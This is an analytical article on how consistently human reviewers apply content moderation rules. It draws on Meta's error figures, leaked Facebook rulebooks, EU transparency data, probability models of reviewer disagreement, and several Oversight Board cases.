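The lack of a clear reference decision is a particular problem for Meta's claim that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people. Meta did not give the human error rate. If it were 10%, the systems' rate would be 8.7%. The 13% figure comes from internal tests, and Infobae found no independent check of it and no description of what counted as an error or which languages the tests covered. Meta says it will move to AI-first enforcement only once the technology consistently outperforms its existing methods, so tests like these help determine whether people or software will do the work.

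### Overturn rates and the European Union's data

In the extra reviews under Meta's cross-check programme, the "overturn rate", meaning the share of reviewed posts that Meta cleared, was much higher than one in ten. For posts by listed users, it ranged from 30% to 90% depending on the period. For posts that an algorithm selected from all users for extra review, it was about 80% in February 2022 and about 70% from March to May.

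The algorithm chose posts partly because they looked like probable mistakes, so a high overturn rate would be expected if it worked, and doesn't mean that most of Meta's removals were wrong. The process was also biased towards leaving posts up, because a post stayed up as soon as one reviewer found no violation. A listed user's post could go through four more reviews after the first. If each of those four reviewers had a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a violating post, and they judged independently, such posts would stay up 34% of the time. Some of the later reviewers could also clear posts under escalation-only policies.

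Meta had too few reviewers to check every post its algorithm flagged as a possible error, which makes the overturn rate more worrying. If nobody reviewed a flagged post within two to four days, Meta carried out its original decision. The Oversight Board considered it highly likely that Meta was wrongly removing a significant number of these posts.

Since September 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required large online platforms to submit a record of each moderation action to a central public database. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found many inconsistencies, most of all in the data from X, formerly Twitter.

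Those inconsistencies are in how platforms reported their actions, and a platform could accurately report decisions that were wrong. The records give the platform's reason for an action and the type of content, but not the post itself, so nobody can use them to judge the post again and check whether the reviewer was right.

The Act also allows users to take a platform's decision to a certified out-of-court dispute body. These bodies do look at individual cases, but their overturn rates depend on who complains. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and gets 99% of them right. If users dispute 2% of the 10,000 wrong decisions and 0.02% of the 990,000 correct ones, the body receives 200 justified complaints and 198 unjustified ones. It would then overturn about half of the decisions it examined, although the platform was wrong only 1% of the time. A rise in the overturn rate could mean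 that the platform had become less accurate, or only that users with weak cases had stopped filing disputes.

### How error relates to disagreement

An error rate can be converted into a rate of disagreement, but only with an assumption about how the errors are distributed. Take a yes/no question with one correct answer, and two reviewers who are each right with probability $a$. If their errors are independent, they disagree when the first is right and the second wrong, or the reverse. The probability of disagreement is

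$$d = 2a(1-a).$$

If two reviewers each make the right keep-or-remove decision 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of posts (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). They are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. At 99% accuracy they disagree on about 2% of posts, and at 80% accuracy on 32%.

The formula fails when some posts are harder than others or when reviewers misread the rules in the same way, because their errors then tend to fall on the same posts. The following table shows three groups in which each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time.

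| Where the errors fall | Error rate | Disagreement between two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer has a 10% chance of error on every post | 10% | 18% |
| Reviewers guess at random on a fifth of posts and get the rest right | 10% | 10% |
| All reviewers misread the rule on the same tenth of posts | 10% | 0% |

In the second row, two reviewers who guess on a fifth of posts will disagree on half of those, or a tenth of the total. In the third row they never disagree, because they always make the same mistake. The general relationship, for reviewers drawn at random from the same group who judge posts separately, is

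$$d = 2\bar{e}(1-\bar{e}) - 2\,\mathrm{Var}(e).$$

Here $e$ is the chance that a reviewer gets a post wrong, $\bar{e}$ is its average over all posts, and $\mathrm{Var}(e)$ measures how much $e$ varies from post to post. The variance can't be negative, so the simple formula gives the highest possible disagreement for a given error rate in such a group. Shared misreadings increase the variance, which lowers disagreement without making anyone more accurate.

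Disagreement sets a minimum for error. When two people give opposite answers to a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average error rate must be at least half their disagreement rate. If each comment had one correct answer, the Reddit moderators who disagreed on 13% and 23% of comments were wrong, on average, at least 6.5% and 11.5% of the time. If their errors were independent, the rates would be slightly higher, about 7% and 13%. The true rates could be much higher if moderators often made the same mistakes.

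Meta's precision of 91% or 92% can't go into the formula, because it covers only content that Meta acted on and combines decisions by people and software. Zuckerberg's figure from 2018 is closer to what the formula requires. If reviewers were wrong in exactly one case in ten, two of them judging the same post would have disagreed from 0% to 18% of the time, depending on how many of their mistakes they shared.

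## What do leaked rulebooks show about the guidance reviewers use?

Reviewers who misread a rule in the same way can agree and still be wrong, so it matters what their instructions tell them to look for. Platforms don't publish much of this guidance, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from leaks at Facebook. The leaked documents mostly replace broad judgements, such as whether a post is racist, with narrower tests that any two reviewers should answer the same way. These tests fully settle some questions but leave others as open as before. Facebook also changed the tests so often that reviewers could be working from different versions.

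### From standards to rules

Lawyers distinguish between standards and rules. "Don't drive too fast" is a standard, and a speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule. A standard states the purpose directly, but two police officers may disagree about what counts as too fast. A rule is easier to apply uniformly, but it catches some safe drivers and lets some dangerous ones through. (Facebook's "Community Standards" consist largely of rules in this sense.)

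Facebook's early guidance relied on standards. In 2008 its reviewers worked from a single page of things to delete, such as nudity and images of Hitler. According to ProPublica, the page ended with an instruction to take down anything else that made them uncomfortable. Many of the reviewers were recent graduates living near San Francisco, and most users were American students, so a reviewer's discomfort was probably a fair guide to how users would feel.

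This approach became harder to sustain as Facebook gained users around the world, opened an office in Dublin in 2009, and began using reviewers in Hyderabad, India, in 2010. Dave Willner, who had joined the content team in 2008, thought that forty students told to delete all racist speech would never agree on what was racist. In 2009 he wrote most of a new rulebook of about 15,000 words. He wanted a post to get the same decision whoever reviewed it, so he replaced value judgements with things a reviewer could see. His example was that people will argue about whether the clothes in a photo are ugly, but they can agree on whether the photo contains an orange hat.

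YouTube's guidance changed in a similar way. In 2006 its reviewers had one page of bullet points, which became a six-page booklet within months. By 2011 the guidance had grown into a long list of rules and exceptions. Users were then uploading 48 hours of video every minute, more than twice as much as two years earlier, and YouTube had outsourced some of the reviewing.

In 2010 or 2011, Facebook trainers gave a new team in India a list of visible features that made a picture too sexual, followed by a general standard, which was to remove anything else that felt sexual or pornographic. Within a day or two, the team was wrongly removing photos of people kissing with open mouths. The reviewers may well have agreed with each other, in which case the standard led them to make the same mistake.

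For *Content or Context Moderation?*, Caplan interviewed representatives of ten platforms about the trade-off between consistency and attention to context. At small platforms such as Vimeo and Medium, which she calls "artisanal", employees review posts by hand and often work in the same place as the people who write the policy. "Industrial" companies such as Facebook and Google separate the two groups, so their reviewers depend on written guidance for things a colleague at a smaller company could explain in person.

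### Visible substitutes for hidden facts

An early leak came in 2012 from a moderator at oDesk, an outsourcing company that reviewed posts for Facebook. The documents, Abuse Standards 6.1 and 6.2, were oDesk's approximation of Facebook's rules, so its reviewers were using a second-hand version. One rule allowed pictures of crushed heads and limbs as long as no insides were showing, which a reviewer could apply without deciding how gruesome the picture was.

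The oDesk manual used a similar method for threats, treating a threat against a private person as credible if it gave at least three of four details: time, place, method and target. A threat to stab a named woman at a frat party qualified because it gave a method, a target and a place. The manual's example of a threat that didn't qualify, to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve, also seems to give a time, a method and a target. The manual excluded it because a credible threat also had to be possible to carry out, so reviewers had to judge plausibility as well as count details.

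The test could also miss frightening messages. "Lisa knows what she did, and she'll pay for it" names only a target, so the test would allow it. Lisa might find it more alarming than a drunken boast about a party, particularly if the sender had threatened her before, but a first-line reviewer usually wouldn't know about that.

Facebook had the same problem with bullying, which usually involves a history between two people that reviewers can't see. It settled on a substitute rule that reviewers would take down a post if a private individual reported it as being about them and said they didn't like it. Jud Hoffman, who managed policy at the time, was sure that some users exploited this rule to remove posts that weren't bullying.

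In May 2017 the Guardian published reporting on another set of training documents, known as the Facebook Files. *Who moderates Facebook moderators?*, an article in the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity, reports that moderators had to allow sexual activity in handmade art but not in digitally made art. Willner had already found that nothing visible in an image makes it art. But a reviewer can often tell a painting from a computer-generated picture, so the method of production may have served as a rough substitute for artistic value. The rule works badly for a charcoal-style drawing made on a tablet, which one reviewer might think is handmade and another might recognise as digital.

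### Protected category plus attack

In June 2017 ProPublica published redrawn versions of slides that Facebook had used to train reviewers on hate speech. Facebook noted that the wording of the rules might have changed slightly in newer versions. *How Facebook Secretly Decides What Counts As Hate Speech* (Consumerist, 2017) reports that the slides reduced the policy to a formula, "Protected category + Attack = hate speech". A post had to contain both parts, so reviewers were to leave up neutral mentions of a protected group and most attacks on groups that Facebook didn't protect.

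Facebook protected people on the basis of race, ethnicity, national origin, religious affiliation, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, and serious disability or disease. The slides also listed traits Facebook didn't protect, including age, occupation, appearance, social class and political ideology.

When an insult targeted a group defined by two traits, Facebook treated the group as protected only if both traits were on its protected list. One slide asked trainees which of three groups they should protect: female drivers, black children or white men. The correct answer was white men, because race and sex were both on the list. Black children were not protected because age was not on the list.

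ProPublica reported that Facebook later added age to the protected traits but still didn't protect subgroups such as female drivers. The table shows how the rule applied before and after that change.

| Group attacked | Traits | Protected in the 2017 slides? | Protected once age was added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | race, sex | yes | yes |
| Irish women | national origin, sex | yes | yes |
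| Irish teens | national origin, age | no | yes |
| Black children | race, age | no | yes |
| Female drivers | sex, occupation or activity | no | no |

Under this rule, adding a detail to a group's description could remove the group's protection but never create it. A post that insulted Irish women broke the rule, but the same insult aimed at Irish women who drive taxis did not. A user who knew this could keep an attack online by adding an occupation.

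The opposite rule would have protected any group with at least one protected trait. This would have included black children but also female drivers, so reviewers would have had to remove insults about women's driving. A person familiar with the decision told ProPublica that Facebook, whose default was to allow speech, chose not to protect subsets because some of them, such as female drivers, didn't seem especially sensitive.

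The rule explains two decisions that look contradictory. Clay Higgins, a US congressman, called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims, and Facebook left his post up. Didi Delgado, a poet and Black Lives Matter activist, wrote that all white people are racist, and Facebook removed her post and disabled her account for seven days. According to ProPublica, the first post attacked a subset of Muslims and the second attacked white people in general. Two reviewers who had both learned the rule could have made the same decision on each post.

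Danielle Citron, a law professor, objected that rules like these protect the people who least need protection. Monika Bickert, then Facebook's head of global policy management, replied that the policies "do not always lead to perfect outcomes" because they apply to a worldwide community with very different ideas about what people should be allowed to share. Citron's criticism is about whether the rule is fair, so it could be correct even if every reviewer applied the rule identically. Bickert's defence would be weaker if reviewers applied the rule inconsistently.

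Facebook's managers could also override the formula. According to the documents, Donald Trump's posts proposing a ban on Muslim immigration broke the written policy against calls to exclude a protected group. Mark Zuckerberg ordered an exemption for them, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by ProPublica. A reviewer who knew only the slides and applied them correctly would have reached the opposite decision.

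### Judgements left to the reviewer

Reviewers can use the formula to determine which groups the rules cover, but they must first decide which group a post is about and whether the post attacks it, and those decisions are often the difficult ones.

A user might write, "Lazy Irish women are ruining this town." The post stays up if "lazy" limits the attack to a subset of Irish women, but comes down if it describes Irish women in general, who are a protected group. Both readings are natural, and a reviewer can't use the lists of traits to choose between them. The Higgins post raises the same difficulty, since a reader might suspect that "radicalized" was meant to describe more Muslims than the word strictly allows.

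The distinction between a religion and its believers also depends on interpretation. It is fairly easy to apply when a post names either Christians or Christianity, the example in Gizmodo's *Leaked Facebook Rules Reveal Why It Won’t Protect Black Children*, but harder to apply to pictures. Facebook originally left up one cartoon, then removed it after ProPublica asked about it, saying that it attacked members of a religion rather than the religion itself. A drawing of a priest or an imam could represent either, and the artist may not have had the distinction in mind.

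Reviewers also had to decide what counted as an attack. Facebook's list of attacks included slurs, curses and calls for violence, but many posts didn't clearly fit any of these. Leslie Mac, who ran a service supporting black activism, told white people in a post that their silence about public racism "is violence". One reviewer could take this as an accusation against a race and another as an appeal to bystanders. Facebook locked her out of her account, then apologised and restored it after the news site TechCrunch wrote about the case.

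Journalists working from the same slides disagreed about one part of the rule. Gizmodo reported that Facebook still banned calls for violence, exclusion or segregation when they targeted a subset. Under that rule, Facebook should have removed the Higgins post, which called for violence. ProPublica reported that the post was acceptable because it targeted a subset. The reporters weren't trained reviewers, and one outlet may have misread the slides, but they disagreed on a basic point that a reviewer would need to know.

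After Syrian refugees began arriving in Europe, Facebook created a "quasi-protected" category for migrants and tried to define an attack on them more exactly. Reviewers had to remove calls for violence against migrants and dehumanising generalisations about them, but not calls to exclude them or milder degrading generalisations. The rules allowed users to call migrants "filthy" but not "filth", because the ban on comparing them to dirt applied only to nouns.

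Two English speakers should usually agree on whether a word is a noun, so the test probably made decisions more uniform. But it is harder to apply in some other languages. In Spanish, *sucio* means "dirty", and *unos sucios* uses the same word as a noun for dirty people. A Spanish-speaking reviewer has to decide whether that is closer to "filthy" or to "filth". Guidance written in English can leave problems like this to individual reviewers. In a later case about Arabic slurs, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for providing guidance only in English.

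Some exceptions required reviewers to make the judgements that the rules were meant to avoid. The slides allowed users to display hate symbols "for political messaging", and illustrated this with a picture of Zuckerberg with a swastika on his sleeve. A reviewer could easily see the swastika, but without a caption it was much harder to tell whether a user had added it to condemn someone or to show support.

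### How long the rules have become

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues counted the words in four platforms' policies while preparing a test of AI moderation. They counted the short descriptions of banned content separately from the reasons for the rules and the details of enforcement.

| Platform | Total words | Enforcement details | Reasons | Descriptions |
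|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26,298 | 21,288 | 3,156 | 1,854 |
| TikTok | 10,643 | 5,840 | 1,993 | 2,810 |
| X | 9,412 | 6,321 | 2,668 | 423 |
| Bluesky | 3,014 | 1,198 | 1,574 | 242 |

Meta's policy is almost nine times as long as Bluesky's and about 75% longer than Willner's first rulebook. Enforcement details make up 81% of Meta's policy, which would take nearly two hours to read once at 240 words a minute.

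Platforms differ in how much of their guidance they publish, so a longer public policy doesn't necessarily mean reviewers have more to learn. Bluesky doesn't disclose its rules for human moderators, so Majumdar and colleagues used the published rules of Hive, an automated service that applies some of Bluesky's labels. Meta's total also excludes any unpublished guidance its reviewers receive.

### Several sources of guidance

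Facebook published much of its internal guidance in 2018, but unpublished material leaked to the New York Times later that year, to BuzzFeed News in 2019, and to The Intercept in January 2025, after Meta had revised its policy on hateful conduct. Reviewers have had to combine the public community standards with internal instructions for implementing them, a document called "Known Questions", and frequent updates.

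Newton (2019), in *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, reported on an outsourced site in Phoenix, Arizona, with about 1,000 moderators. Of four sources of guidance, he considered Facebook's internal tools for distributing information perhaps the most problematic. Gruber (2019) noted that the tools showed reviewers an algorithmic feed rather than a chronological one. A reviewer may therefore see an old instruction above the one that replaced it.

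BuzzFeed News' *Burt's Bush And XXXTentacion's Death* drew on hundreds of pages of documents, including 18 policy updates from 2018 and 2019. An update was typically a presentation of 10 to 20 slides on unrelated subjects. One from December 2018 covered the vomiting emoji, dead suicide bombers, pictures of cannibals and dangerous viral challenges. Another put a rule on selling animals in the middle of broad changes to the policy on eating disorders and self-harm.

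It doesn't take much carelessness for reviewers to end up with different versions. Suppose that each reviewer misses one update in twenty, independently and at random. The chance of having read all 18 is

$$0.95^{18} \approx 0.40.$$

If a post's outcome depends on one update, the chance that exactly one of two reviewers has read it is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%. The two could then reach different decisions even if each perfectly applied the guidance they knew.

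Sometimes all the reviewers were working from outdated guidance. When the actor Burt Reynolds died in September 2018, users posted a famous nude photo of him, and outsourced reviewers removed it because it showed pubic hair. By the next day, Facebook had told the press that the removals were a mistake and that it would restore the photos, but it took another four days to tell the reviewers about the exception. Reviewers who removed the photo during that time were following their latest instructions but contradicting the company's public position.

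Contractors added their own interpretations. At Cognizant, which employed the Phoenix moderators, team leaders collected questions for Facebook in a spreadsheet, and many went unanswered. Reviewers said that one middle manager did most of the site's policy interpretation, and most couldn't tell whether a clarification came from Facebook or from Cognizant. Reviewers who rely on one person's reading may agree closely with each other and still differ from reviewers at another contractor's site.

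After the rapper XXXTentacion was shot dead in June 2018, Cognizant's leaders told reviewers to mark posts mocking his death as cruel. Facebook then told them to do the opposite, on the grounds that he was a violent criminal. Its written exemption covered people convicted of violent or sexual crimes, but he had died awaiting trial. So the same joke could get a warning one day and none later, although the written rule hadn't changed.

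Reviewers also complained about appeals to the "spirit of the policy". One described a post by a user who was clearly selling marijuana but never mentioned a sale. Reviewers left it up under the guidelines until an update required them to follow the spirit of the policy and delete it. Such an instruction may correct an obvious failure of the written rule, but it brings back the open-ended judgement that Willner had tried to remove.

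In August 2018 Facebook's reviewers had to decide how to handle jokes about the death of John McCain, a US senator who died of a brain tumour at 81. Facebook treated mockery of a "premature" death differently from mockery of other deaths but hadn't defined "premature". One reviewer thought that colleagues were treating every death as premature. Another remembered a debate about whether McCain's death was premature, since he had outlived the average American man. A few months later Facebook defined a premature death as one with an external cause, such as an accident, murder or suicide. Jokes about McCain's death were therefore allowed, but a separate rule on serious illness still banned jokes about his cancer.

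An auditor who checked the August decisions against the new definition would have found many errors, but reviewers had no definition to follow at the time. Facebook may not have had a settled answer either. Tarleton Gillespie, a researcher at Microsoft who studies moderation, told BuzzFeed News that "the policies aren't clear at the top", although Facebook presents passing them down as the only problem. Facebook replied that its rules have to change as society does and that it was working to communicate them efficiently. It had also introduced a new way for outsourced reviewers to suggest policy changes.

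## What do Oversight Board cases show about reviewers reading the same rule?

The Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals against Meta's decisions, works in panels of five, and a majority of the full Board must approve each panel's ruling. The Board can question Meta about how the company handled a post, so its published decisions often show how many reviewers saw the post, in what order, and what each one decided.

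In the studies of disagreement, no two paid reviewers independently judged the same post. These case histories partly fill that gap, but they are weaker evidence than a controlled study because the Board picks the posts and the reviewers may not have judged them independently.

### Five reviewers and a list of slurs

In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer Arab culture published a post with several images, each showing an Arabic word that people use to insult effeminate men. In the caption, in Arabic and English, the author said that people had used one of these words against them, that they did not "condone or encourage the use of these words", and that they wanted to reclaim the words.

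Five reviewers, all fluent in Arabic, then judged the post in turn, according to the Oversight Board's 2022 decision *Reclaiming Arabic words*.

| Review | What prompted it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report for adult nudity or sexual activity | No action |
| 2 | Report for sexual solicitation | Removed as hate speech |
| 3 | Author's appeal | Restored |
| 4 | Report for hate speech | Removed as hate speech |
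| 5 | Author's second appeal | Removal upheld |

This is inconsistency in the strict sense. Three reviewers would have removed the post and two would have left it up, so six of the ten possible pairs of reviewers disagreed. The first reviewer perhaps shouldn't count, because she was answering a complaint about nudity and may have checked only for that. But the second reviewer removed the post for hate speech after a complaint about sexual solicitation, so reviewers could evidently apply rules that the complaint hadn't mentioned. Without the first reviewer, half of the remaining pairs disagreed.

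Meta's hate speech policy banned slurs, but two exceptions covered this post. People could use a slur "self-referentially or in an empowering way", and they could quote hate speech to condemn it or raise awareness of it. Users had to make their intent clear, as this author had. A reviewer therefore had to spot a listed slur and then check the surrounding text to see whether an exception applied. Three of the five reviewers either skipped the second step or got it wrong. Meta told the Board that these reviewers had based the removals on the images of two of the words.

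The reviewers read the post in Arabic, but their internal guidance was in English. Meta said that this kept enforcement uniform worldwide and that all its reviewers were fluent in English. Using a single text also avoids the risk of a faulty translation, but the Board still recommended translating the guidance into Modern Standard Arabic. A translation might reduce mistakes, but the language of the guidance can't fully explain this case, since the reviewer who restored the post presumably had the same English text as the others.

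Meta also keeps separate lists of slurs for different "markets", which it defines by language or dialect and country. It had sent this post to its Arabic and Maghreb markets. After the Board took the case, Meta audited one of the words, dropped it from the Arabic list and kept it on the Maghreb list. Two reviewers working from different lists might now both follow their instructions and reach opposite decisions on that word. The Board couldn't tell from Meta's answers whether a word listed for one market was banned everywhere.

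Meta eventually restored the post because an employee happened to notice the removal and filled in an internal form. The Board pointed out that an employee is much less likely to notice a mistake if the post isn't in English or comes from an account with few American followers. The author told the Board that homophobic trolls had reported the account in large numbers, much as Annie Ramsey's group had reported posts together on Facebook.

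### Forty reviews of the Knin cartoon

The reviewers who judged the Croatian cartoon never disagreed with each other. In December 2021 a Facebook page with over 50,000 followers posted an edited version of Disney's "The Pied Piper", in which rats overrun the city of Knin until a piper leads them into a tractor and they disappear for ever. Users reported it 397 times, 362 of them for hate speech. Meta told the Oversight Board that about 40 "human reviewer decisions" had found no violation, most of them on appeal, and that nobody had escalated the video. All the reviewers spoke Croatian. (The Board's summary refers to about 40 moderators, but one person may have made several of the decisions.)

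The video never mentions Serbs, so a viewer has to infer from local clues that the rats represent them. Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb entity during the war of the 1990s, and Croatian forces retook it in 1995 in an operation that reportedly killed or displaced many Serb civilians. Some Serbs fled on tractors. The piper comes from Čavoglave, a village associated with an anti-Serb song, and the rats sing about a Serb leader from the Second World War.

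Meta's rule banned comparing ethnic groups to animals seen as inferior. It didn't specify whether the comparison had to be explicit, naming the group as a caption calling Serbs rats would have, or could be implicit, identifying the group through clues. The Board concluded that reviewers had consistently read the rule as requiring an explicit comparison.

That reading is plausible, but it is inferred from the outcomes. Some reviewers may have watched only part of the video, which lasted over two minutes, and reviewers on appeal may have deferred to earlier decisions. They are less likely to have missed the reference, since the comments under the video showed that ordinary viewers understood it. Meta had also told its reviewers to apply the letter of the policy and not to evaluate intent. A Croatian reviewer could have known whom the rats represented and still thought her instructions required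 her to leave the video up.

Meta's policy team then had trouble deciding what the rule meant. When the Board selected the case in January 2022, the team decided that the video violated the spirit of the policy but not its letter, and removed it. Meta makes a "spirit of the policy" decision when the stated reasons for a rule clearly cover a situation that its wording doesn't directly address. While drafting its explanation for the Board, Meta changed its mind again and decided that the wording did cover implicit references, so the video had violated the letter of the policy.

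If the video violated only the spirit of the policy, as Meta first said, the reviewers made no mistakes, because they had instructions to apply the letter. If it violated the letter, as Meta said in its second explanation, all of the roughly 40 decisions were wrong. An auditor would therefore have found an error rate of 0% or 100% depending on which explanation they used, although neither the video nor the wording of the rule had changed.

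The Board accepted the second reading but disagreed with Meta about the ban on incitement. It found that the cartoon also broke this rule because it celebrated a violent expulsion. Meta argued that expulsion without violence isn't a violent threat, and that the cartoon would need a more overt connection to the violence of 1995 to break the rule.

A Polish case from 2023 also involved an indirect reference. A user posted a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about "curtains that hang themselves". According to the Oversight Board, 11 users reported it 12 times, but Meta's automated systems sent only two of the reports to human reviewers, both under the rules on suicide and self-injury. Both reviewers found no violation, and neither escalated the post. Three users appealed, and the only appeal to reach a human reviewer was again about suicide, according to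 Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Post in Polish targeting trans people* (2024). That reviewer also left the post up. No reviewer received a report of hate speech, which may have made it easier to read the words as a tasteless joke about curtains.

### Figures of speech read as death threats

In the Croatian case, reviewers left up a disguised attack because they read it literally. In the Oversight Board's *United States posts discussing abortion* (2023), reading literally led reviewers to remove three harmless posts as death threats. In each post, all from March 2023, the author mocked political opponents by pretending to speak for them.

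One post, in a Facebook group opposed to abortion, attributed the line "So we'll just kill you instead" to the other side. The other two criticised a South Carolina bill that would have allowed the death penalty for people who had abortions. An Instagram user described the bill's sponsors as "so pro-life we'll kill you dead if you get an abortion". A Facebook user asked whether their position was that "it's wrong to kill so we are going to kill you".

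Software flagged each post as possibly hostile and sent it to a reviewer.

| Post | First review | Appeal | Third review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook group, against abortion | Remove | Remove | – |
| Instagram, against the bill | Remove | Remove | – |
| Facebook, against the bill | Remove | Keep | Remove |

The full decision confirms that six of the seven reviewers wrongly found a death threat. Meta reversed all three removals after the Board selected the cases. The third post went to a tie-breaker under Meta's usual best-of-three process. In the Arabic case, one reviewer had been enough to restore the post on appeal, and the Board doesn't explain why the process differed.

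Meta's policy defined threats to include "statements of intent to commit violence", and "we'll kill you" matches that definition if the reviewer doesn't consider who "we" refers to. But Meta acknowledged in its stated reasons for the policy that people often talk about violence without meaning it. A reviewer had to recognise that the author was imitating somebody else, which is easy with the whole post and some knowledge of American politics. The seven reviewers worked in the Asia Pacific region and in Central and South Asia, and the Board thought they might have missed the political context. Location can't be the whole explanation, because the one reviewer who got it right also worked in one of those regions. Meta had given reviewers no specific guidance on posts about abortion under this policy.

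Meta carried out an internal "root cause analysis" of each removal and blamed human error every time, "despite correct protocols in place". The Board wasn't satisfied, because Meta hadn't shown that the errors were isolated.

Six mistakes in seven reviews is much weaker evidence of a wider problem than it looks, because of how the posts reached the Board. Suppose that reviewers judge 100,000 harmless posts containing violent figures of speech, that each reviewer wrongly sees a threat 10% of the time, independently of the others, and that every user whose post is removed appeals. Reviewers would remove about 10,000 posts at first, and 19% of those removals would survive appeal, leaving about 1,900 posts wrongly removed. The Board could choose three of these and find a similar run of mistakes, even though each reviewer was right 90% of the time. It could also find the same three histories if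 most reviewers would misread this kind of sarcasm, so readers can't tell from its decision which is the case.

The accuracy data in the decision don't settle the question either. In the first quarter of 2023, Meta removed or put a warning screen over 12.4 million Facebook posts and 7.7 million Instagram posts under its policy on violence and incitement. It later restored about 315,000 (2.5%) of the Facebook posts and 96,000 (1.2%) of the Instagram posts. These percentages aren't error rates because, as the Board noted, many users don't appeal, some appeals are decided wrongly, and the figures leave out real threats that Meta missed.

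The Board therefore asked for the data that Meta uses to check its own accuracy, and suggested 500 items from Facebook and 500 from Instagram, all in English and from American users. A random sample of 500 would estimate an error rate of around 10% to within about three percentage points. The estimate for posts about abortion would be much less precise, because if one post in 50 were about abortion, the sample would contain only about ten of them.

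### One image from an eight-part poem

In January 2025 an Instagram user in Argentina posted a poem as a carousel of eight text images. The poem criticised the government of President Javier Milei and urged readers to join a protest. The second image contained slurs for gay men and trans women, in a line suggesting that readers might feel unaffected because they belonged to none of the groups under attack.

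Meta's software flagged that image and sent it to a reviewer, who couldn't see the other seven. The reviewer removed it, and a second reviewer upheld the removal on appeal. After the Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* case began, Meta's policy experts read all eight images and restored the missing one. Meta said the full carousel showed that the author had used the slurs to condemn the treatment of marginalised groups.

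The first reviewer and the policy experts applied the same rule to different evidence. The Board considered it "virtually impossible" to recognise the permitted use from the second image alone. A platform that audited the first reviewer against the experts' decision would record an error, but more training in the rule wouldn't have prevented it, because she hadn't seen the rest of the poem. Meta gave the Board information about when reviewers can see a whole carousel but refused to let the Board publish it, so outsiders can't tell how common this problem is.

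Even with all eight images, reviewers might have disagreed. Internal guidance defined condemnation as "denouncing or challenging the use of the slur or hateful conduct", and the poem didn't directly do either. The Board acknowledged that the post touched on several exceptions but didn't fit neatly into any one. Meta read the poem as condemning Milei's government. The Board thought that reading possible, but considered it crucial that the author was also condemning people who stayed at home.

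Meta had told the Board in an earlier case that asking reviewers to guess at intent "invites subjectivity, bias, and inequitable enforcement". But since January 2025 its policy has allowed a slur under these exceptions only when the user's intent is clear. Meta sees no conflict, because reviewers may consider intent that is "clear on the face of the content". Its example was a post that says "I denounce the use of" a particular slur. Reviewers would probably agree about such a sentence, but few people write that explicitly, and the instruction gives reviewers little help with a poem, a joke or a sarcastic caption.

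The carousel format led to a different mistake in the Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*, a short decision from 2026. A Brazilian user had posted a carousel of nine images about older lesbian couples whom society had described as close friends. Two contained a slur that the user said lesbians like her were reclaiming. Meta removed a third image, which contained no slur, and restored it after the Board raised the case. The Board doesn't say whether a person or software made the decision to remove it.

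### An exception that first-line reviewers could not use

The Indian case in the Oversight Board's *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* (August 2026) is unusual because Meta's specialists made the same mistake as its reviewers. In November 2025, an Indian news organisation posted a video in which a woman on a bus films the man beside her as he tries to grope her, and confronts him. The caption praised her reaction and raised the issue of women's safety.

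Reviewers judged the post three times, once on an appeal by the news organisation, and each time found that it broke the policy on sexual exploitation. Meta's policy experts, who saw it after an escalation, agreed. But the policy had an exception for videos of non-consensual touching shared to raise awareness, if the victim wasn't identifiable, there was no nudity, and the post had no "entertainment or sensational context". Meta decided that the video met these conditions only after the Board selected the case.

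The exception came from an earlier case, *India sexual harassment video* (2023), in which the Oversight Board called for one that reviewers could apply in at-scale review. Meta created the exception but made it escalation-only, so a first-line reviewer who saw the bus video could only pass it on to someone with the power to apply the exception. The reviewers may have followed their instructions correctly up to that point, so the experts' decision is harder to explain.

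Meta said that an internal reviewer with regional expertise had concluded that the post didn't meet the exception's contextual criteria. One possible reason is the word "sensational", which Meta didn't define in its public policy or internal guidance. If footage of an assault appears on the page of a news organisation with 1.1 million followers, one expert might consider it sensational and another might consider it ordinary reporting. Facebook's reviewers had the same difficulty in 2018 with the undefined word "premature" in its rule on mocking deaths.

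The second video in the case, from Brazil, showed a man on a bus holding his genitals through his clothes. Users reported it for prostitution and nudity, but reviewers removed it under a third rule, on "creepshots", which bans secretly taken images of people's sexualised body parts if the poster intends to mock, sexualise or identify the person shown. A reviewer upheld the removal on appeal. Meta later decided that the poster had none of these aims, and the Board agreed.

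The Board blamed a mismatch between the public rule and the internal guidance, which it said forced reviewers to remove the video. But according to Meta, the guidance banned videos condemning public masturbation only if they also mocked, sexualised or identified the person. The Board found that this video did none of those things, so the guidance does not seem to have required its removal. Reviewers may instead have disagreed with the Board about whether the video identified the man. It showed his face in profile, and the text gave the bus route and the stop where he got off. The Board saw no attempt to identify him, but a reviewer could reasonably have thought that a neighbour would recognise him.

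### No record of the reviewers' reasons

Meta repeatedly couldn't answer when the Board asked why its reviewers had made these mistakes. In the Arabic case it said it "did not speculate", because reviewers don't document their reasons. It gave the same explanation for the six mistakes about abortion. In 2021 two reviewers wrongly removed a shared Al Jazeera news item about a threat by the armed wing of Hamas, and Facebook told the Board it couldn't explain their decisions either.

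Very different mistakes can lead to a record that contains only "removed, hate speech". In the Arabic case, the second reviewer might have seen a listed slur and never read the caption, in which case more time might have helped. If she read the caption but didn't know that an exception existed, training might have helped. If she knew the exception but thought that "reclaim" wasn't clear enough, a clearer rule might have helped. Meta's finding of "human review error" in the abortion cases doesn't identify which kind of mistake the reviewers made.

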